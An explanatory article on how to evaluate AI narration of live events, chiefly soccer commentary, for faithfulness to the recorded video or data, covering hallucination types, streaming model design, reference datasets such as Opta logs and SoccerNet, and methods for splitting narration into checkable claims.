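# Evaluating AI narration of live events for faithfulness to what happened

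## What it means for live narration to be faithful

In AI narration of a live event, an AI system reports in text or speech what is happening or has just happened. Such systems call soccer matches and video games, write the alerts that home cameras send to a phone, and summarise meetings. Their output is usually fluent, so a listener can't tell from the wording whether what it describes took place. A narration is faithful if the record the system received, such as the video or a transcript, supports what the system reports. To test this, an evaluator divides the narration into claims, which are the smallest parts that can be true or false on their own, and checks each one.

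The main forms of narration differ in the input the system uses. Play-by-play commentary starts from video. The system is a video-language model, which takes in video frames and text and produces text. Researchers call it a streaming model if it produces its words while the video is still arriving. Commentary can also start from a data feed alone. In esports, game software logs each elimination with its time and the players involved, and *MOBA-VL* (Zhong, Zhao et al., 2026) cites two systems from 2022 that wrote commentary from match logs.

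A camera alert is much shorter ("a person is at the front door"), and for most of the day the system should output nothing. A meeting summary usually starts from a speech-recognition transcript, and the system can draw on the whole meeting. This makes it the least live of these forms, but people still read it as an account of what just happened and act on it.

### From event to record to narration

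A camera, microphone or data operator records an event, and the AI system turns that record into narration. Mistakes can enter at either step. Speech recognition, for example, tends to garble names. *SoccerNarrate* (Jia, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a name error rate of 28.4% for SoccerNet-Echoes, a collection of automatic transcripts of soccer commentary. A summary that followed such a transcript exactly would still contain many wrong names.

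Faithfulness therefore has to be distinguished from truth. Faithfulness concerns only the step from record to narration, while truth concerns the whole path from the event. All four combinations occur:

- Faithful and true: the video shows the ball crossing the line, and the commentary reports a goal.
- Faithful and false: a data operator credits the goal to the wrong player, and commentary written from the feed repeats the name.
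- Unfaithful and true: the commentary adds that this is the striker's tenth goal of the season, which nothing in the video shows but which happens to be correct.
- Unfaithful and false: the commentary announces a red card, and the referee has shown no card at all.

The faithful but false case matters most to anyone repairing a system, because retraining the model won't fix a bad feed. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) points out that an evaluator can check a summary against its source without any separate ground truth. To check whether narration is true, an evaluator must compare it with a reference, or account of what happened, that doesn't share the record's mistakes.

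Faithfulness is also relative to a particular record. Describing a goal as "a volley from outside the box" may be faithful to the video. But if the system received only a feed entry with the scorer and the minute, it has added that detail, even if the detail is accurate.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for output that the record contradicts or does not support, and they usually distinguish two kinds. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definitions: an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source can neither support nor contradict. If the scoreboard in the picture shows 2–1 and the commentary gives the score as 1–1, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the commentary adds the striker's season tally, which the picture doesn't show,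 the hallucination is extrinsic even if the tally is correct.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues asked trained annotators to mark the unsupported parts of one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning they added information that was not in the article, and over 90% of these additions were wrong. The systems that wrote the summaries were far weaker than those of 2026, so these rates are weak evidence about current narration. But the study also found that models with more general training produced a higher share of true additions. Better models may therefore make more claims that are correct but unfaithful, which are awkward to score.

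People disagree about whether to count such claims as errors. Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that are factual and improve the summary, as when background knowledge adds useful colour to a sports report. But nobody can verify an addition from the record, which is a reason for caution. Tolerating additions seems reasonable for a soccer broadcast but is harder to defend for a camera alert, where an owner may call the police over a detail that the camera never captured.

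Papers also define the terms differently. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and counts output that the input doesn't support as intrinsic. For video, *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination as plausible text that contradicts the visible evidence, although its categories also include claims for which no visual evidence exists. Two published hallucination rates may therefore count different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a proposal that avoids part of this confusion by judging factuality against an outside authority and hallucination only against the evidence that the model was supposed to use.

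### How a streaming model works

Jia and colleagues built SoccerNarrate, a model with a typical design. It repeats one short cycle every second throughout a match.

The cycle begins with sampling: the model receives two frames per second of video, while a broadcast typically carries 24 or more. MOBA-VL, the esports model of Zhong and colleagues, receives one. A deflection or handball that lasts a fifth of a second can fall between two frames. The model then receives only the moments before and after it, and may describe what usually happens in between.

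The new frames join a limited memory. Jia and colleagues keep the latest 16 seconds of pictures, the most recent 512 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), and 512 tokens from the very start, which keep the model's calculations stable. This arrangement comes from *StreamingVLM* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced it so that the computation needed at each step would not grow with the length of the video. As a result, the model's only record of a foul from half a minute ago is what it said about it. If those words were wrong, the pictures that could correct them are gone. If the model never mentioned a booking, it has no record of it, and a later count of bookings may be too low.

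Other designs discard old context in different ways. MOBA-VL lets its memory grow for 32 seconds and then rebuilds it from the last four seconds of video and commentary. *Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) keeps about 200 seconds of frames and replaces everything older with text summaries, which extends the memory to about 12 hours. A mistake in a summary then becomes part of the record used for all later narration.

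Finally, the model adds a few words or stays silent. SoccerNarrate marks silence with "...", and *Real-Time Generation of Game Video Commentary with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses a special "wait" token. *Proact-VL* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision to speak from the choice of words. Its model computes a speaking probability each second and produces words only if that probability reaches a fixed threshold. A lower threshold tends to produce more false alarms and fewer omissions. The model's output becomes part of its input for the next second, so an early mistake can affect later sentences.

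Jia and colleagues found that one-second fragments of human commentary rarely name the event, and that a clear mention usually takes several seconds. A streaming model may therefore start a sentence before the play has finished and then have to complete it whatever happens next.

Training adds another source of error. Streaming commentary models learn from transcripts of human commentators, who talk about much besides the match. Xu and colleagues used a language model to remove advertisements and monologues from their transcripts and to correct names, but much team information and season history remained. Only 14,786 of their 52,530 clips had more than 80% of the talk describing the action as it happened. Human commentators have notes for the background material, but a model trained on their transcripts will produce similar statements even without notes. Jia and colleagues report that SoccerNarrate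 sometimes states a player's season record with nothing to support it, either at the start of a match or after earlier context has dropped out of memory.

### The kinds of error

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe how a claim relates to the record. For a live event, it also helps to describe how and when the narration departs from what happened.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example from a soccer match |
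|---|---|---|
| Invented event | Nothing of the sort happened | "That's a yellow card" during a spell of quiet passing |
| Wrong event type | Something happened, but not this | "Free kick" when the referee has given a corner |
| Wrong person or number | The event is right and a detail is wrong | The goal goes to the player who made the pass |
| Wrong order | The events are real, the sequence is not | "He was booked, then fouled the keeper", when the foul came first |
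| Premature claim | The claim comes before the event | "It's in!" while the ball is still on its way |
| Late claim | The claim comes too long after the event | A substitution reported two minutes afterwards |
| Omission | An event that mattered is missing | Talk about the midfield while a player takes a penalty |

These errors are not equally common. Jia and colleagues sorted SoccerNarrate's false claims and found that 78% fell within 30 seconds of a real event but gave the wrong type. Another 18% had no real event nearby, and 4% were late. The 78% probably overstates how often the model confused one event with another, since soccer events often come in quick succession. A foul leads to a free kick, for example, and a shot can become a goal. Still, a listener who hears "goal" for a saved shot has been misled, even if the model reacted to the right part of the match. When SoccerNarrate missed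 an event, it named a neighbouring one, reported the event too late, or described players and their movements without saying what had happened. It was never silent or merely generic. These results come from one model in one sport, and a language model decided which events the commentary had mentioned. Narration of footage from a camera that watches an empty driveway all night would likely have a different mix of errors.

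Video adds errors of order, number and identity to the familiar mistakes about still images. Huang and colleagues class these as distortions, where the evidence is in the video but the model gets the sequence, duration, count or identity wrong. They class a claim as a fabrication when there is no clear visual evidence for it and the model has relied on typical patterns or on sound. For example, a model might report a goal because of a loud cheer, even though the video doesn't show one. A model may also report that an action was completed because such actions usually are. *MoHallBench* (2026) tests for this with clips that stop before the end of a jump or a throw, and checks whether the model reports the landing anyway.

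### What live conditions change

Unlike a person summarising a recorded match, a streaming model cannot look ahead to the ending, so it is prone to premature claims. In a test from *PhoStream* (2026), some models answered before anyone had declared the winner. *PACE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, IP-IBench, that 92.7% of the wrong replies Google's since-superseded Gemini 3 Pro started unprompted came before the event in question had finished.

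Whether a claim is faithful also depends on its timing. Guo and colleagues give the example of a viewer who asks how many seasonings a cook uses. Halfway through the recipe, a model may answer "two" every time. That answer is faithful to the video so far, but it is wrong as a final total because a third seasoning is still to come. Conversely, "It's in!" is unsupported if the model generates it while the ball is in flight, even if the ball goes in a second later. An evaluator who compares the claim only with the final score would mark a lucky guess as correct.

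A live narration system has little time to check its claims. MOBA-VL must finish each turn within one second, and Zhong and colleagues measured a median of 559 milliseconds on a 50-minute match. On the same match, LiveCC, an earlier commentary model, took a median of about 20 seconds to process each second of video, so even accurate claims would have arrived far too late. Speech can add further delay. *Low-Latency Real-Time Audio Game Commentary System via LLM-Based Parallel Text Generation* (2026) describes a common design that begins the next line only after the current one has finished playing, so commentary on a goal has to wait until the previous remark ends.

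Live narration also can't be taken back once it is delivered. Guo and colleagues include this in their definition of the task, in which the system can add replies but cannot retract them. A commentator can correct a mistake, but by then some of the audience will have cheered or closed the app.

Last, silence is a permitted answer and often the only right one. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "Tell me when the water boils", which calls for no words while the pot simmers. The benchmark includes 69 videos in which the requested event never comes, and one system built for real-time interaction replied on 89.9% of them. A home camera that behaved this way would send false alerts, and its owners would stop reading them. Human volunteers who answered during live playback scored 77.2 out of 100 for silence on tasks that asked for an alert.

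A system could avoid all false claims by saying nothing, so evaluators need to measure both precision and recall. Precision is the share of the narration's claims that match something in the reference. Recall is the share of the events in the reference that the narration reported. If the reference lists five goals and the narration correctly reports only one, precision is 100% and recall is 20%.

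## Establishing what happened

To check a narration, an evaluator needs a more reliable reference. For a soccer match, the four main sources are event logs sold by data companies, annotated matches published by researchers, human commentary, and a person rewatching the video. All four leave things out, and a true claim can look invented if the source omits the event it describes.

### Official event logs

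Companies such as Opta employ two trained operators to log each match live, one for each team. They record every action on the ball with its type, the player and the time to the second. This makes the log a good check on who did what, but it has little on anything away from the ball, such as a player limping back into position.

Liu, Hopkins and colleagues (2013), in *Inter-operator reliability of live football match statistics from OPTA Sportsdata*, tested how closely two operators agree. Four operators, unaware of the study, logged a match between Real Madrid and Valencia, producing two independent logs for each team. Entries could match only if they were timed within two seconds of each other. The operators agreed on 1,509 events, including every goal, card, foul and substitution. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 for one team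 and 0.94 for the other.

Many of the disagreements were about what to call an action. Of the 26 actions that one operator logged as clearances by Real Madrid, the other logged 15 as clearances, four as headers, three as interceptions and two as passes, and did not log the other two. This was only one match, and operators who learn the same definitions can make the same mistakes. Still, *The Validity and Reliability of Live Football Match Statistics* reports similarly high agreement between operators at a second company, Champdas, whose figures were also close to Opta's.

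Other weaknesses appear when evaluators combine logs. *VERSA* (2026) points out that times entered by hand can drift from the real ones, and that companies use different terms for similar actions, such as "Error" at Bepro and "Miscontrol" at StatsBomb. Broadcast statistics are a poor substitute for a log. *The reliability of television broadcasting statistics in soccer* compared four broadcasters' figures for 15 matches with an independent analysis. The average error was above 10% for five of the six statistics and as high as 59.51%.

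Logs cost money, and they can't serve as an independent check on a system that writes its narration from the same log.

### Labels made by annotators

The most widely used public labels come from SoccerNet, which began in 2018 with 500 broadcast matches and is still growing (*SoccerNet 2026 Challenges Results*, 2026). *SoccerNet-v2* (Deliège, Cioppa and colleagues, 2020) expanded the event labels to 17 classes. Engineering students who followed soccer marked 110,458 events, or about one every 25 seconds. Each label records the event's class, a single timestamp, the team, and whether the broadcast showed the event. The labels don't name players, so they can't be used to check whether a commentary credited the right scorer.

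The table gives the moment each label marks. The last column shows the share of these events that human broadcast commentators mentioned, as Jia and colleagues measured it.

| Event | Moment that the label marks | Mentioned by commentators |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The ball crosses the line | 89.5% |
| Red card | The referee shows the card | 88.7% |
| Yellow card | The referee shows the card | 73.2% |
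| Second yellow, then red | The referee shows the red card | 70.3% |
| Substitution | The replaced player leaves the pitch | 62.5% |
| Shot on target | A player shoots and the ball heads for the goal frame | 60.8% |
| Shot off target | A player shoots and the ball heads elsewhere | 58.2% |
| Offside | The assistant referee raises the flag | 54.3% |
| Penalty | A player takes the kick | 54.2% |
| Foul | A player commits the foul | 52.0% |
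| Corner | A player takes the kick | 45.5% |
| Direct free kick | A player takes it, aiming to score or facing a wall | 31.8% |
| Ball out of play | The ball crosses an outer line | 22.9% |
| Kick-off | The first pass of a half, or after a goal | 21.0% |
| Indirect free kick | A player takes it without trying to score | 15.1% |
| Throw-in | A player throws the ball | 9.3% |
| Clearance | The goalkeeper takes a goal kick | 6.8% |

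Some of these definitions differ from ordinary usage. Under the laws of soccer, the offence determines whether a free kick is direct or indirect, but in SoccerNet the label depends on what the kicker seems to intend. A "clearance" in SoccerNet is a goal kick, while in Opta's log it is any attempt to get the ball away from danger. A commentator could therefore use these terms correctly and still contradict the label.

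Annotators took about 105 minutes to label the events of a match, and their labels were good but imperfect. All the annotators labelled the same match, and Deliège and colleagues scored each person's labels against everyone else's. The average score was 80.5% on SoccerNet's usual accuracy measure, which combines results for time tolerances from 5 to 60 seconds.

SoccerNet's matches are also old, dating from 2015 to 2017, before these competitions introduced video review. *Towards Universal Soccer Video Understanding* (Rao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a newer collection, SoccerReplay-1988, which has 1,988 matches up to the 2023–24 season and 24 event types, including one for video review. Where a match had no event labels, a language model derived them from text commentary. A manual check of 2% of the data found 98% accuracy.

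Checking existing labels can't reveal events that have no label. SoccerReplay-1988 has about 75 labelled events per match, compared with 221 in SoccerNet. The label schemes also differ. *SoccerMaster* (2025) merges direct and indirect free kicks when it converts SoccerNet's 17 classes into the newer 24, so a system that confuses the two would lose points only under the old scheme.

### The words of human commentators

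Commentary is plentiful, and unlike a list of labels, it describes how things happened. It comes as text from live-score websites or as speech from broadcasts. *SoccerNet-Caption* (Mkhallati, Cioppa and colleagues, 2023) provides almost 37,000 text comments for about 716 hours of SoccerNet video. But people type these comments after the event, with varying delays.

In *MatchTime*, Rao, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the delay. They recruited 20 fans to watch 49 of these matches in full and move each comment to the moment it described. If the broadcast replayed an event, the fans used the time it first happened. Of 3,267 comments, only 26.29% had originally fallen within a 10-second window around the event. The comments were off by 16.63 seconds on average, with errors ranging from 108 seconds early to 152 seconds late. An evaluator who used the original comment times as a reference could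 mark a prompt and accurate report of a goal as premature.

The same team then automated the correction. Their system transcribes the broadcast speech, uses a language model to match the transcript with the text comments, and then compares each comment with video frames from 45 seconds before to 30 seconds after its estimated time. On four matches not used in training, the average error fell from 13.89 to 6.89 seconds, and the share of comments inside the 10-second window rose from 35.32% to 80.73%. That is good enough for much training data, but about one comment in five was still outside the window.

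Broadcast speech stays closer to the action but must be transcribed. *SoccerNet-Echoes* (Gautam, Sarkhoosh and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe commentary in ten languages from 550 matches, then translated the results into English with Google Translate. It also compared the output of three versions of Whisper with checked transcripts of 20 English-language matches. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the correct text, was between 44% and 55%, and the newest version did worst. Whisper also sometimes repeated phrases that nobody had said.

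Translation can change which event is reported. In one of their printed examples, a Russian commentator says the referee has awarded a free kick, but the English version has "penalty". An evaluator who relied on the English version would look for a penalty that never took place.

Names are easier to correct. Jia and colleagues had a language model find the names in their own transcripts and matched each one by sound to the team lists, changing "Daicha" to "Dyche", for example. In their check of 30 matches, the error rate for player and team names fell from 28.4% to 0.1%. They also give the 28.4% figure for SoccerNet-Echoes. This method corrects misspelled names but doesn't fix cases where the commentator named the wrong player.

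Manual transcription avoids many of these problems but covers fewer matches. Two datasets, both called GOAL, took this route:

- Qi, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GOAL*, had ten native English speakers correct automatic transcripts of 20 full matches, align them with the video, and sort each sentence into scene description, background or comment. The sorting is useful because only scene descriptions belong in an account of what happened.
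- Suglia, Vanzo and colleagues (2022), in *Going for GOAL*, paid professional transcribers to work on 1,107 highlight videos and gave them the line-ups to help with names. Highlights leave out most of the quiet play, so they are little use for testing whether a system invents events when nothing is happening.

Even a perfect transcript is an incomplete reference, because commentators leave out much of what they see. Based on Jia and colleagues' counts, commentators mentioned only about a third of the 74,909 labelled events, and 52% of fouls. If an evaluator used the commentary as the reference, a system that correctly reported every foul would score only 52% precision on fouls, because nearly half of its true claims would count as inventions. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they call having only one commentary per clip "too strict" for evaluating models.

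Commentators also add things that the video doesn't show. *Towards Automatic Soccer Commentary Generation with Knowledge-Enhanced Visual Reasoning* (Jin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found background knowledge in 15.02% of televised commentary and 3.16% of live text. A transcript is better evidence that an event happened than that it didn't, so a claim with no match in a reference transcript should count as unverified until someone checks the video.

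### A fresh viewing

Watching the video again is the most flexible option. A viewer can check claims that no dataset labels, such as "he's holding his hamstring", and can distinguish an invented event from one the commentator ignored. The main obstacle is the time it takes. SoccerNet's annotators needed longer than the match itself to mark 17 kinds of event, and a full description would take longer still.

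Reviewers can save time by starting with a log or a set of labels and checking only the claims that don't match it. Jia and colleagues counted 4,352 unmatched event claims by their SoccerNarrate model in 45 matches, about 97 per match. At half a minute of video per claim, a reviewer would watch about 48 minutes per match. This method finds true claims that the reference lacks, but it can't find events that the reference and the narration both left out, because reviewers check only what the narration claimed.

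A viewer who has just read "he pulled the shirt" may be more likely to see a pull. It is safer to have viewers write down what happened before they read the narration, at least for a sample of the match.

### Events that are hard to label

In SoccerNet, 18% of the labelled events happened off screen in the broadcast video, often because the director was showing a replay. For example, a replay of a missed shot may run past the goal kick, and viewers infer from what comes next that the goalkeeper took it. The annotators estimated the times of these events. It would be unfair to penalize a system that follows only the broadcast for omitting them. If the system does report one, the claim is an inference that may be true, so the evaluator needs SoccerNet's visibility tag to score it separately.

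Evaluators can avoid this problem where they can install fixed cameras. *SoccerTrack v2* (2025) covers ten university matches with panoramic cameras that film the whole pitch throughout. It labels 21,428 actions on the ball and identifies the player for 99.5% of them. An evaluator could use such footage as the reference while giving the narration system an ordinary broadcast view.

One passage of play can also have two correct labels. For example, a defender trips an attacker, the referee shows a yellow card, and the attacking team takes a free kick, all within half a minute. Among SoccerNarrate's errors near real events, Jia and colleagues counted 280 confusions between fouls and free kicks, 148 between fouls and cards, and 110 between shots and goals. Some of these are real mistakes, but others may be correct descriptions whose wording fitted a neighbouring label. The reference should link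 such events so that the evaluator can accept any true description of the sequence and still reject a card that the referee never showed.

Overturned decisions are harder, because the correct account changes. Suppose that the referee gives a goal and cancels it for offside after a video review:

| Match clock | What the reference should record | A supported claim | An unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
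| 10:19 | The ball goes in and the referee gives a goal | "It's a goal!" | "The flag is up" |
| 10:50 | A review begins | "They're checking for offside" | "The goal stands" |
| 12:05 | The referee cancels the goal | "Still nil–nil" | "One–nil" |

The reference needs to record both the final outcome and what a viewer could have known at each moment. If it recorded only the final outcome, "It's a goal!" at 10:19 would count as an invention, and a system that stayed silent as the ball went in would not be penalized. Recording only the first decision would mean that "One–nil" was still marked correct at 13:00 and the correct score was marked wrong. In a summary written after the match, "the home team scored" should be judged against the final outcome.

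Some live data feeds already keep this kind of history. According to Sportradar's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company normally sends goals, cards and penalties as "pending" at first, then confirms or cancels them. It can also delete a confirmed event, restore a deleted one, or change a yellow card to a red. A commentary system that announces a pending goal as certain goes beyond what the feed has confirmed.

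An evaluator should save these messages as they arrive, with the time of each, because a file downloaded after the match may contain only the latest version. The message format can also change. Sportradar's *Release Log* describes a field that marked the result of a video review as "upheld" or "overturned". In a later entry, Sportradar announced that it had removed the field and that users should instead read the result from descriptions such as "no_goal".

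### Building the reference and scoring a human

The following procedure works for any kind of event, although the figures come from soccer.

1. Write the definitions before anyone labels the event. For each type of event, state what counts, which instant gets the time, and what to do about replays, cancelled decisions and events off camera.
2. Have two people label the same material independently, without seeing the narration.
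3. Measure their agreement for each type of event. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two people agree on 90% of labels and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75. An overall figure can hide problems with rare events. In the Opta test, 715 of the 1,509 agreed events were passes.
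4. Settle the disputes. A third person can choose between two labels, and if the definitions allow both, the reference should keep both. For times, the median of three people's labels works well. The team behind *ELASTIC* (2026) had three soccer analysts time 3,498 events frame by frame. Their times differed by about 0.6 of a frame on average, or 0.024 seconds, and the team judged the median reliable for 99.3% of events.
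5. Score a human narrator with the same reference and the same method.

The last step shows how much true narration the method would reject. Jia and colleagues are unusual in having published such a test. Using the SoccerNet labels as the reference, they found that human commentary had an overall precision of 48.0%, and 24.9% for goals. The figure for goals is low because commentators anticipate events and return to them later, while the scoring method credits only one mention of each goal, close to the time it happened. Precision was highest for the ball going out of play, at 81.6%, probably in part because this happens so often that almost any mention falls near a real case. The paper gives the average across event types as 38.5%, but the 14 figures it lists average 42.9%, so the overall figure of 48.0% is safer to use.

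SoccerNarrate's overall precision was 48.8%, about the same as the human result. The model may still be less accurate than a commentator, because the method may reject a human's claims for bad timing and a model's claims for being false. An evaluator has to read a sample of the rejected claims from both to find out why they were rejected.

The human score isn't a strict upper limit either, because commentators may choose to talk about something other than the event. SoccerNarrate mentioned 96.8% of goals and 87.2% of fouls, more than the commentators did, although Jia and colleagues measured human recall on more matches and with a slightly different matching rule.

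The human standard is much higher for names. Jin and colleagues removed the players' names from commentary on five matches and asked three expert commentators to identify the players from the video. The experts were right 96.3% of the time. For 84.5% of their correct answers, they used cues beyond the wide view of the pitch, such as close-ups and the context of the match.

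## Splitting narration into claims

Once the reference is ready, the evaluator rewrites the narration as a list of claims, each worded so that a reviewer can check it without reading the rest. A single sentence of commentary often reports several things, and one verdict on the whole sentence would not show which of them was wrong.

### A worked passage

Suppose that an AI system calls an invented match between City and Rovers. Varga plays for City and Lind for Rovers.

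> "Varga brings down Lind on the edge of the box, and he's off! Straight red. Lind takes the free kick himself... and he's scored! An absolute rocket, and you won't see a better free kick all year. That's his sixth of the season, and this City defence is tiring."

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method that uses a language model to extract claims from chatbot answers. It removes content that can't be verified, clears up ambiguous wording, and then splits the rest into separate claims. The same order works for commentary, but the evaluator also has to look for hidden assumptions and repeated claims.

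"You won't see a better free kick all year" is an opinion, so it produces no claim. "An absolute rocket" is an exaggeration, which the evaluator handles separately.

The next step is to resolve the pronouns. "He's off" could mean that the referee has sent Varga off or that Lind has gone off injured, but the words "straight red" make the first meaning clear. "He's scored" and "his sixth" both refer to Lind. Claimify accepts a reading if a group of readers would probably agree on it. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, even the clear parts. For live narration it is better to keep the clear parts, because a dropped sentence may contain an invented goal, which would go unchecked.

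The passage also contains presuppositions, which *FactKG* (2023), a collection of claims for testing fact-checking systems, defines as things a speaker assumes to be true before speaking. "The free kick" assumes that the referee awarded one. "That's his sixth of the season" assumes that Lind has just scored. If the goalkeeper had saved the shot, the mistake about the goal would also make the season total wrong. The evaluator can check the total separately by rewording it as "Lind had five goals this season before this shot", which is true or false whatever happened to the shot. A presupposition may also be the only mention of an event, as in "He'll regret missing that penalty" when the narration never reports the miss directly.

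Finally, the passage mentions the same free kick twice, but it should appear only once on the list. Otherwise a system could raise its precision by repeating facts it had already got right. "Another free kick" would be a separate claim, because it reports a new event.

| No. | Claim | Words in the passage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varga fouled Lind | "Varga brings down Lind" | Video or event log |
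| 2 | The foul was at the edge of the penalty area | "on the edge of the box" | Video |
| 3 | The referee showed Varga a straight red card | "he's off! Straight red" | Video or event log |
| 4 | Lind took the free kick | "takes the free kick himself"; "a better free kick" | Video or event log |
| 5 | Lind scored from the free kick | "he's scored"; assumed in "that's his sixth" | Video or event log |
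| 6 | Lind had five goals this season before this one | "his sixth of the season" | Season statistics |
| 7 | City's defenders are tiring | "this City defence is tiring" | Running data or an expert's view |
| Set apart | Exaggeration: the shot was hard | "An absolute rocket" | Several viewers' judgement |
| Set apart | Opinion | "you won't see a better free kick all year" | None |

### How small a claim should be

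Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that a statement about a plastic bag ban in California can yield the claim "California exists". Similarly, "Lind scored" contains "somebody scored" and "Lind is on the pitch". Adding such trivial truths would raise the system's precision without improving the commentary. A practical rule is to stop when the parts would no longer need separate evidence.

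Splitting helps most where sentences are dense. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting raised fact-checking accuracy on all five benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 25.8 percentage points. The smallest gain was on claims that were already simple, and the largest was on scientific claims that often contained two or three facts. Splitting helps a lot with the first sentence of the passage but not at all with "Corner to Rovers".

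The choice of method also affects the result. Metropolitansky and Larson ran several methods on 396 chatbot answers. VeriScore produced 7,420 claims and DnD produced 27,717. Almost all of VeriScore's claims (99.2%) followed from the text, but they covered only 56.1% of the verifiable details. DnD covered 92.2% of the details, but 10.9% of its claims didn't follow from the text. Claimify came close to the best on both measures: 99.0% of its claims followed from the text, and they covered 87.6% of the details. All the methods ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so the gaps may be smaller now. Even so, an evaluator who compares two narration systems should split both narrations with the same method and read a sample of the claims. Otherwise the evaluator could mistake a splitting error for a narration error.

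Keeping a long statement whole causes a different problem, since one wrong detail makes all of it false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) divides a statement into a core fact and its qualifiers, such as a time or place, and scores each part. If Varga fouled Lind near the halfway line, the statement "Varga fouled Lind on the edge of the box" would score one out of two instead of zero, because the core fact is right and only the place is wrong. The overall score is the share of distinct parts that the evidence supports. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, these scores differed from human scores by 0.079 to 0.085 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For VeriScore, which keeps the details attached, the difference was 0.087 to 0.090. The gain is small, but the method also records which detail was wrong, which helps anyone repairing the system.

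If Varga never touched Lind, marking claim 2 as another error would penalize the same mistake twice, because claim 2 depends on that contact. One option is to report separately any claims that depend on a false core fact.

A claim can also lose too much context. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest adding the missing detail and seeing whether the verdict changes. Claim 6 doesn't name a competition. If Lind had five goals in the league and eight in all competitions, the verdict would depend on which total the commentary referred to, so the claim should include that detail. If he had played only in the league, the missing detail wouldn't matter.

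Vague commentary is easier to get right. Jin and colleagues point out that earlier soccer systems usually didn't name players. "A player scores" is true of any goal, so an evaluator should record that the name is missing and not treat the claim as equal to "Lind scores".

### Marking errors in basketball reports

In an older method, people mark mistakes directly in the text instead of working from a list of claims. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, tried it on 21 basketball reports, averaging 289 words, that three AI systems had written from game statistics. Three people who followed basketball marked every error in each report, gave it a category and suggested a correction. The researchers kept the majority view and counted 418 errors, or about 20 per report.

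| Category | What it covers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A wrong figure, in digits or words | 184 |
| Name | A wrong person, team, place or day of the week | 105 |
| Word | Another wrong word, such as "out-scored" for the team that scored less | 80 |
| Context | A phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion | 19 |
| Not checkable | A statement that is impossible or too slow to check | 6 |
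| Other | Any other mistake | 3 |
| No majority | The annotators disagreed about the error | 21 |

Splitting a text into claims can easily hide errors that depend on context. In one example, a sentence about Marc Gasol of the Memphis Grizzlies is followed by "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. The claim "Thomas scored 15 points" would pass a check, even though the report is misleading. To catch the error, the evaluator has to include the implied team in the claim: "Thomas scored 15 points for the Grizzlies".

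Thomson and Reiter judged whether statements were true, regardless of what data the system had received. They therefore counted a lucky guess about a team's next opponent as correct, although it was unfaithful in the sense used here.

Counting errors turned out to be harder than finding them. If a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill, an annotator could mark one wrong name or two wrong numbers. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the option with the fewest corrections, which gives one error here, but a list of claims would contain two false ones. Error counts from the two methods are not interchangeable. Annotators also disagreed about whether "they" counts as a second error when it refers to a team the report has already misnamed.

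The method cost about $30 per report, so its inventors looked for something cheaper. *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021) describes a competition in which four teams tried to find the 622 errors in 30 further reports. The best result came from Laval University, where software highlighted suspicious passages and one person then checked the text. Together they found 84.1% of the errors, and 87.9% of the errors they reported were real. The best fully automatic checker found 69.1% of the errors, and 75.6% of the errors it reported were real.

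None of the automatic checkers found any context errors. They also did poorly on comparisons, such as a claim that one team was "out-scoring" the other in a quarter that ended 28–28. Claims like "the only other player to reach double figures" were hard too, because verifying them requires checking every player on the team. These checkers predate current language models, so their error rates are out of date, but such sentences are still good tests for a judge.

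Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) later applied the method to human writing in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*. They found 63 errors in 40 human reports, or 1.58 per report, excluding statements the annotators couldn't check. The three AI systems averaged between 16 and 23.3 errors per report by the same count. The human reports averaged 3.25 uncheckable statements, compared with about one for the systems. The researchers suggest that human writers had first-hand and historical information, while the systems were usually making things up. An uncheckable claim is therefore weak evidence of an error unless the evaluator knows what information the narrator had.

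### Opinion and exaggeration

Sports commentary is full of judgements, and scoring them as facts would be unfair. *DecMetrics* (2025), a paper on splitting text into claims, warns that assuming every statement is verifiable can wrongly penalize a model. An evaluator can leave pure opinions out of the score but should still record how many there are, because narration made up only of opinions tells listeners very little.

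Many opinions contain a factual claim. "A scandalous red card" is an opinion about the decision, but it also includes the claim that the referee showed a red card. The evaluator should keep that claim and set aside "scandalous".

Exaggeration has a plain meaning that people can check, at least roughly. "An absolute rocket" is acceptable for most hard shots and misleading for a weak one that the goalkeeper fumbled. Similarly, when a human writer called all but one of the Indiana Pacers' players "ice cold", the basketball annotators objected because two others had shot fairly well. They also rejected "desperate" for a team that had won half its games with 19 still to play.

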